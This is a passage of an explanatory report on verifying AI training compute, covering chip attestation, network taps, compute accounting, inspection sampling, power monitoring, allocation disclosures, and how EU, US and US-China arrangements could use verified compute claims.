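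FlexHEG's supporters have a partial answer in the modified network card, which doesn't require redesigning the AI chip. An open design could also reduce dependence on one manufacturer, though Peigné and colleagues expect that getting countries to agree on it would take even longer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* goes further, arguing that researchers should largely give up on chips that rival states can both trust and instead combine devices that each side trusts separately.

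None of these estimates comes from building the technology, so the exact ranges don't mean much. But even the optimistic ones are too long for an agreement that governments want to sign next year. Such an agreement would have to start with taps, guards and whatever attestation existing chips provide.

### Whom to trust, and with what

| | Attestation by existing chips | Taps owned by the verifier | Purpose-built parts |
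|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier must trust | The chip's manufacturer and suppliers | Its own devices, and the people guarding the site | The makers of the part and its enclosure |
| What the verifier could learn | Which software the prover runs | Hashes, traffic volumes, and anything that leaks from the secure facility | Whatever the part reports, or leaks if its maker hid a back door in it |
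| Use in existing clusters | Only on chips that support it | Yes, on suitable optical links | Mostly no, though new network cards might fit |
| How a problem appears | An invalid signature or an unfamiliar measurement | Missing traffic, or data that don't match a hash | A broken seal, a silent device or an impossible count |

A verifier can recover hashed contents that are easy to guess. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier would have to try only about 200,000 possibilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, or combining many packets in each hash, which solves the problem with almost no overhead.

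### Telling a fault from tampering

The warning signs in the last row of the table are hard to interpret because they can have innocent causes. An unfamiliar measurement may mean that the prover loaded forbidden software, or that a technician installed an update. A hash may fail to match because the prover lied, because a stray particle flipped a bit, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. A broken seal is more suspicious, but technicians in a large data centre often replace faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's record of interruptions that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

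A prover could fake some of these failures and encode a message in the moment at which each answer breaks off. This would carry about a thousand bits a day, which is far too little to export a model but enough for a short message about what a hidden computation found. A device that belongs to the verifier could also leak information in the other direction by failing on purpose. The draft system overview therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

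It also proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that continue until they identify either an error or a deliberate violation.

One reader objected that this leaves the most important part unspecified. If false alarms were common enough, a cheat wouldn't need to avoid the checks, because the verifier would learn to ignore real alarms. The objection was mainly about the AI agents that the draft would use to decide whether a computation was permitted, and their judgements are bound to be less reliable than a comparison of two hashes. But it also applies to hash comparisons unless the hashes from honest training match almost every time, and nobody has yet measured how often they do in a large cluster with taps installed.

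## Accounting for all of a developer's computation

A developer with a genuine record of one training run could still have carried out a larger one, on other chips or on the same chips a month later. To rule that out, a verifier has to know how many chips the developer can use and what each of them was doing for every hour of the period being checked. Compute accounting does this by comparing the total computation a set of chips could have done with the work declared for them.

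No government yet verifies that a developer has accounted for all of its computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that European, American and British policies have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check that they have disclosed every relevant run.

### What 90 days on 16,384 chips could hold

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that Meta's 16,384 H100s achieved 40% of this, close to the 41% Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Together they would perform

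16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the Llama run take about 68 days. If the chips were available for 90 days, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the other 22 days, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A developer could therefore record the Llama run accurately and still have done a second run large enough to fall under the law.

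The result depends heavily on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve:

| Utilisation | Days for the declared run | Room left in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | None |
| 35% | 78 | 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 68 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 45% | 60 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 54 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

If the chips ran above about 38% utilisation, they had enough spare capacity for more than 10^25 FLOP of undeclared computation. At 30%, the declared run would fill the whole period, so a developer hiding computation would want the verifier to believe that its chips were slow. The verifier can test such a claim by timing a re-run of a few segments on the same type of cluster.

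Timing segments doesn't establish how long the cluster was idle. Hardware faults often interrupted Meta's run, so even an honest developer's account will have some time missing because of repairs and restarts, and the verifier needs evidence of those too.

The developer could do more computation in the 22 spare days by training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit, so at the same utilisation the developer could do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

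Accounting in chip-hours avoids some of these assumptions. The 16,384 chips provided 35.4 million chip-hours over 90 days and the declared run used 26.7 million, so the developer has to explain the other 8.7 million. The verifier needs to estimate speed only to work out how large a run could fit in the unexplained hours.

### Sampling chips for traces of training

Shavit proposed in 2023 to look for undeclared runs on the chips themselves. His framework would work as follows:

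1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It also hashes them, and either keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, however small.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
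4. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that explains it. The two sides then check the transcript on a neutral cluster.

A large model is spread over many chips, each holding a slice of millions or billions of weights. Two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same slice, so inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Small runs need transcripts too, because otherwise inspectors couldn't tell whether a slice came from a small run or a forbidden one.

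The number of chips to inspect depends on how many of them hold a trace. Suppose that the forbidden run takes H FLOP and lasts T days, that the owner has C chips, and that each chip can perform a FLOP per day and saves f snapshots per day on average. If the inspectors also work in periods of T days, the share of chips with a trace is at least

q = H / (aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

The first factor is the smallest share of the developer's chips that could have completed the run in time, and the second is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, the developer needs at least 3,800 H100s working at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will hold a trace. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, q is about 3.6%, and 63 random inspections have a 90% chance of finding a trace. Repeating this every 30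 days takes roughly 770 inspections a year.

A run ten times larger leaves traces on ten times as many chips, so the inspectors need about a tenth of the sample. Shavit gives these figures for an owner with 100,000 H100s:

| Size of the run | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

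For fixed H, the number of inspections is proportional to the number of chips. Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as if they had one owner, because several companies could each contribute a few chips to the same run.

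The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. Snapshots from the first H FLOP don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. A regulator who wants to catch smaller violations can halve H and double the number of inspections.

One of the harder problems is that data-centre chips also run climate models and other scientific software. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work from training, so he expected some chips to need an exemption from logging. Inspectors could then confirm only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the owner let them monitor. Another problem is that the framework needs a reliable way to check transcripts, and re-execution doesn't yet provide one.

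### Chips missing from the count

An inspector can sample only the chips in the directory. Shavit suggested counting chips at the factory, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could produce chips advanced enough for efficient training. A record would then track each chip from owner to owner. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of training chips by then, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Because of these missing chips and less efficient consumer chips, the framework can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size.

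A list of owners also doesn't show who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of the computing power available to China was in data centres it reached remotely, and that the share was a third for computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. Counting only the chips Chinese companies own would therefore miss much of the computing power they can use for training.

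Companies that rent out chips keep billing records of who their customers are and how many chip-hours they buy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes these records as usable now, but one provider's records don't include chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere. A customer might also split or alter its work so that no single job attracts a regulator's attention. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring". They derived a detection method from what cloud providers could realistically observe, and concluded that detection is probably feasible.

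Published weights can sometimes be used to check which chips a developer used. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that a research group called UnemploymentLabs recreated the random starting weights of several models with different numbers of processor cores and threads, and looked for the arrangement that matched the published values. Six models from four Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The method relies on the fact that different GPUs can generate different random numbers from the same seed, which caused problems for Srivastava and colleagues.

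This could expose a developer who declared the wrong type of chip, but it doesn't help much in counting chips. UnemploymentLabs had little confidence in its estimates of how many chips the developers used. The match also concerns the chips that generated the starting weights, which may not be the ones that did the training. The method works only for models whose weights are public.

### Training spread over many small sites

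A training run of 10^25 FLOP usually takes place in a large data centre, which is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examined whether a developer could avoid using one by spreading the run over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. He limited each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, the lowest threshold for registering a cluster in any proposal he found, and gave the developer up to two years to finish the run.

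| Training compute | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

For 10^25 FLOP, this costs about three times as much as using a single cluster. That is enough to deter a company with no reason to hide, but not a well-funded developer determined to break the rule.

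The developer would get a worse model for its money, because the limited memory at small sites would force the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the model from the run of 10^26 FLOP would be about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. A rule that counts FLOP therefore overstates what a distributed run can achieve.

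These figures come from a simulation based on limited experience. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the 10^25 in the table. Rahman took his main efficiency estimates from experiments in which at most 16 copies of a model trained in parallel, and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. He considers it a robust finding that distributed training can cross the thresholds, but says the exact values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Some of his assumptions, such as an ample supply of fresh training data, also favour the developer.

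Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic or limiting bandwidth. He recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, limiting the computing power and memory of unregistered clusters, and ordinary intelligence work. Tracking chips is especially effective against distributed training, which is inefficient and so requires more chips.

This is an argument for counting chips instead of buildings. Shavit's inspectors choose chips from a directory, so a chip in a small office is as likely to be inspected as one in a large data centre. But exemptions would have to be very small. Exempting 0.1% of 10 million chips would leave 10,000 outside the system, far more than the 544 used in Rahman's configuration for 10^25 FLOP.

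### Publishing where the compute goes

Once the verifier has a list of chips, the developer still has to say what the chips were used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland is a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable models.

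The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company reported, and that the company has no computing they can't see. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching the chips off requires both checks, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, if a company promised not to use a new model internally for three months, the auditors would have to confirm that none of its chips was running the model. Lifland describes his confidence in the argument as "medium".

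A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how such a system might work. The company would log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also identify the code, the datasets and any further jobs it started. For a job that runs a finished model, the log would also include the model, the number of tokens, whether the output goes into training, and the text unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it.

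The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware was idle. It then uses AI systems and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, after a third-party auditor has verified them. In their example, the disclosure reads:

| Use | Share of compute |
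|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities work, in the first and third rows, uses 66% of the company's compute. Dean and Larsen show how the company could reduce this to 20%, mostly by serving more customers. In the blog version of their proposal, they roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". The Institute for Progress proposes a version in which compute would move to other uses only after automated AI research had crossed a defined risk threshold.

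Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

### How far to trust the totals

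Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Two of their main worries are computing done outside the company and capabilities work filed under another heading. They say either can happen without anyone deciding to lie, as staff learn which descriptions make the figures look better. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that executives don't know about. To discourage misreporting, they want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for example by becoming part of a company's financial reports.

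They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. The 6% figure is a projection for their proposed system, not an audit result.

Whether a 6% margin of error is acceptable depends on the claim. If the margin is 6% of all the company's compute, an auditor could easily tell a company that spends 66% on capabilities from one that spends 20%. But a company with a million H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and 6% of that is 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B about 20 times. A disclosure with this margin could support a cap on a company's total research but couldn't rule out a single forbidden run.

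*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and running models, are not enough to show whether a developer is following detailed rules, and calls for tamper-evident records of individual jobs. The logs that Dean and Larsen describe cover individual jobs, but the company's own software writes them, so the auditor needs another way to check whether they are true.

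AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests first checking whether the jobs that use the most compute are capabilities research. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it gives a dishonest company a reason to keep its jobs small.

The categories are open to dispute. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even safety research that does so as a side effect, and admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities like this create loopholes in laws based on compute. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make the figures harder to manipulate and more consistent between companies without penalising developers for work that reduces risk.

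A full account also reveals much more than proof of a single run does. A rival who could read the logs would learn which research a company is prioritizing and how many customers it has. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes this as a recurring problem in arms control, where providing more assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves more doubt. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

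### Checking that idle chips are idle

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future. The amount is easier to check than the allocation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from indicators such as power use and network traffic, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it on work that operators had disguised.

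Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while idle, training or running a finished model. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the two permitted activities, idling and running a finished model, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

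The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 16,384 GPUs would raise about 45,000 false alarms a day. A large hidden run would probably set off thousands of monitors at once, which might distinguish it from scattered false alarms, but this would need to be tested on a cluster.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the mistake was obvious because the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. But when the recording secretly included training, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, so the verifier has to supervise the recording.

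### Training that looks like something else

Even a perfect detector of training steps would miss some of the computation used to develop a model. The formula C = 6ND covers pre-training, in which the model learns from existing text. Developers also use models to write training data and to produce the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 15 trillion tokens and trains a model with 8 billion weights on them. Generating the tokens takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the small model takes only 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The record of the training run would be accurate, but it would cover only about 6% of the developer's computation and none of the computation Meta used to train Llama.

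In reinforcement learning, the share of computation that a count of training steps misses depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Producing an attempt takes a third as much computation as learning from it, so the count misses a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every attempt, and 77% if it keeps one in ten. The running FLOP counter that Peigné and colleagues propose would miss the same computation unless the declared program included producing the attempts as well as learning from them.

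Dean and Larsen try to close this gap by counting the production and filtering of training data as capabilities work, along with the attempts made in reinforcement learning. This work is hard to tell apart from ordinary service. When a model answers a programming question, the chips do the same calculations whether the company only sends the answer to a customer or saves it for training. Kimpson's monitor treats running a finished model as permitted, so it would not raise an alarm. An auditor has to find out where the answers go, so the proposed logs include a column for whether the output feeds into training.

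If the company might lie in that column, the verifier can try to stop the answers from reaching a training cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing the declared outputs of data centres that serve customers, strictly enough that the capacity for smuggling out hidden attempts falls below 0.01%. It presents this as one of several restrictions, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around the restrictions, if they could at all, assuming that AI systems aren't rapidly speeding up the research.

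## Using verified compute claims in law and international agreements

Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a set number of operations. Developers do the counting themselves, and none of these laws requires technical proof that the figure is right. Self-reporting may be good enough for companies that fear fines and lawsuits, but rival governments would want better evidence before they limited their own AI programmes. Public accounts of the talks between the United States and China don't mention compute.

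### What the laws ask developers to count

A developer that exceeds a legal compute threshold has to report this and accept the duties that follow. A claim to be below the threshold is harder to verify, and its exact meaning depends on the wording of the law.

| Rule | What a developer outside the stricter duties claims | Evidence accepted now |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | This model took no more than 10^25 FLOP | The developer's estimate, and documents if the European Commission asks for them |
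| California's SB 53 | None of our models took more than 10^26 operations | The developer's own judgement |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | The developer's own judgement |
| Illinois's audit law | Whatever the auditor has to confirm | An outside audit |
| White House accord | Nothing binding | The companies' own controls and audits |

The EU threshold applies to each model, so a developer claiming that a model falls below it needs to prove an upper bound on that model's compute. The California and New York thresholds apply to the company, so a company that considers itself exempt is claiming that none of its training runs exceeded the limit, which is much harder to prove.

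The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate compute from the model's architecture, as in C = 6ND, or from the hardware:

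C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

For Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips running for 67 days at 41% of 989 trillion FLOP per second gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as 6ND. The match is reassuring if the inputs are accurate, but the developer supplies all of them. The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

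The Act counts synthetic data generation as well as training. A developer that trained a small model on 15 trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B would be over the threshold, because generating those tokens alone takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. California's definition includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same developer's total might be much smaller under that definition.

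Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the source code. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers probably cover training logs and checkpoints. But the Act doesn't require developers to record a training run so that someone else can repeat it, and the checkpoints may no longer exist if an expert asks for them a year later.

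SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish its FLOP count, but it protects employees who report violations, and an employee is probably the state's best chance of learning about a training run that the company has hidden.

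An outside auditor like the one Illinois's law provides for may have no reason to look at compute, because the auditor can properly compare a company's conduct with its safety policy without recalculating any training runs. For the audit to support a compute claim, the law or the auditor's contract would have to require the transcript, the chip records and a test of both.

The accord that President Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI has even less force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The one thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The article's author used to negotiate binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment.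 By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, requirements that the accord leaves for later. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Washington also has a private rulebook for frontier models, so outsiders can't tell what evidence of compute it requires, if any.

A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes the order as evidence that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rule. The United Nations noted in 2025 that Chinese rules also include self-reporting requirements.

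### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

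Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. They planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

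A treaty that limits training looks unlikely. At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries.

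The incident channel is more modest but could be useful preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A duty to declare training runs would also need all of this. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, along with joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

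Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn general aims into checkable claims. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat the three as complementary. They are cautious about timing because the methods differ in maturity and practical arrangements will need testing, further research and the involvement of authorities and industry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more demanding plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of AI research until development could proceed safely. Verification is a key part of it because they expect little trust between the parties.

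### Six ways to check a rival

Baker and colleagues studied what rival states would need for rules on large-scale AI, which they define as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as declared, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres.

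They then describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, answer all four questions.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The closest view of what the chips did | Depends on suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Some could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
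| Sensors outside the chips, with re-execution | Could fit existing chips | Needs trusted clusters and unsolved technical work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

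Proof of learning belongs to the third layer. It helps confirm that the declared work was done, while sensors such as power meters help show whether the chips also did undeclared work.

A cheat will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose the verifier has a 99% chance of detecting a false training record and a 95% chance of detecting undeclared work in a known data centre, but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A state that knows this will build a hidden data centre, so the verifier's chance of catching it is about 40%. Better proofs of the declared training run wouldn't improve that chance.

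Other layers could raise the 40% chance of detection. If three methods each had a 40% chance of finding the hidden site and failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". That is more plausible for a chip and a whistleblower than for whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence, because a state that limits its secret to a small group of loyal people defeats all three.

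Still, governments could use the layers that rely on people sooner than the others. Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme might work in a country that watches its engineers closely. The verifier has its own secure building near the developer's offices, and the developer must regularly send relevant employees there. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so nobody can tell who reported something. Employees can help expose a violation without knowing that one occurred. For example, an engineer might notice only that the declared size of a project doesn't match what the team built. A hidden data centre also needs builders, guards, accountants and chip suppliers, who could report what they see.

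Forecasts for the technical layers vary. Harack concluded in 2025 that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years given serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. These conclusions are compatible only if governments fund that effort well before they need the results.

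### Declaring runs above a threshold

A duty to declare large training runs is one of the more modest agreements two rivals could make, because both can still train whatever they like. War on the Rocks examines a version in which the United States and China must announce any run above a set amount of compute before it starts and carry it out under monitoring, so each side gets a warning of what the other is building.

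Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and suppose that one country declares a cluster of 100,000 H100s and a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on it. (A real country would have several clusters and newer chips.) Before the run, its government submits:

- a list of all its large clusters and their chips
- the place, dates and planned compute of the run
- commitments to the training program, the data and the starting weights

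The company keeps tamper-evident records during the run and accounts each month for whatever else the chips did. In the War on the Rocks version, national law requires companies to keep these records, and a secretariat run by both countries compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, technical protections would keep the weights, data and code confidential, releasing little more than the result of each check.

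The verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments to confirm that the country hasn't exaggerated the declared run to hide other work. It also checks that the starting weights came from an agreed random generator or from an earlier declared run. Since the rule concerns only the size of a run, nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous, which removes one of the four questions.

The remaining step is to account for the cluster's compute. Over 180 days, the cluster provides 432 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared run takes 140 million, so the country has to explain the other 292 million. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation would take 70 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total. If the chips somehow ran at full speed, it would take 28 million, or 6.5%. The verifier can therefore exclude a hidden run of this size on this cluster only if fewer than 28 million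 chip-hours remain unexplained.

A cheat could also do half of an undeclared run in a known cluster and half in a hidden one, so that neither half reaches the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin, such as having each check look for violations half as large. The limit on unexplained time at 40% utilisation would then be 8% instead of 16%.

The accounting gets harder as countries acquire more chips. If a country has a million H100s, a hidden training run at 40% utilisation would use only 1.6% of its total chip-hours. Dean and Larsen hope for a margin of error of about 6% in company disclosures, which would leave room for three such runs.

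The accounts also have to be frequent. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation finishes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. With half-yearly accounts, the other side could learn about the model months after it was trained, however accurate the accounts were. For an agreement whose main purpose is to give warning, monthly accounts are barely frequent enough, and weekly ones would be better.

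### When the numbers don't match

Suppose the country can't explain 90 million chip-hours. That is enough for an undeclared run, but it might also be the result of hardware repairs, badly kept logs or military work that the government won't discuss. Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. They cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts for such questions.
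2. It investigates the suspicious cluster by re-running more segments, interviewing more staff or inspecting more chips.
3. It asks for more intrusive access. People might examine records that only automated programs could read until then.
4. It demands that some or all of the clusters shut down while the investigation continues.
5. The other parties impose part of the agreed penalty, so that a country can't commit a large violation as a series of doubtful small ones.

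In this example, repair logs might account for 30 million chip-hours. The remaining 60 million are too few for an undeclared run at 40% utilisation but enough at 47%. The investigators could then time a few segments to see whether 47% is realistic on that cluster. If it is, they can't tell from these numbers whether an undeclared run took place, and will need other evidence, such as a checkpoint or a witness.

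The verifier also has to work out who is responsible, since the company may have deceived its government or the government may have ordered the run. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud providers and governments report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A government that promptly reports a company was probably not involved, but if it says nothing for six months about a very large run on its own territory, there is reason to suspect it.

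Even with a perfect match, the country might have more than the 100,000 chips, or a company could rent chips in a third country that never signed the agreement. War on the Rocks acknowledges that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. A developer could also divide a run between thousands of small sites to avoid reporting it, although this would be expensive, since Rahman estimates that the hardware for 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. A government that believed a secret lead would be decisive might still pay that much.

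### More assurance exposes more secrets

In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed, among other things, about whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

War on the Rocks stresses that no technical expert had worked out either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept. A limit on unexplained chip-hours would reflect the same kind of judgment. A calculation can show that 70 million are enough for an undeclared training run, but whether to tolerate 20 million or 60 million is a political decision.

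The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to check that its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a war. How serious the conflict is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and visible from a distance, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A training cluster resembles both. It is a large industrial site with a heavy power supply, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

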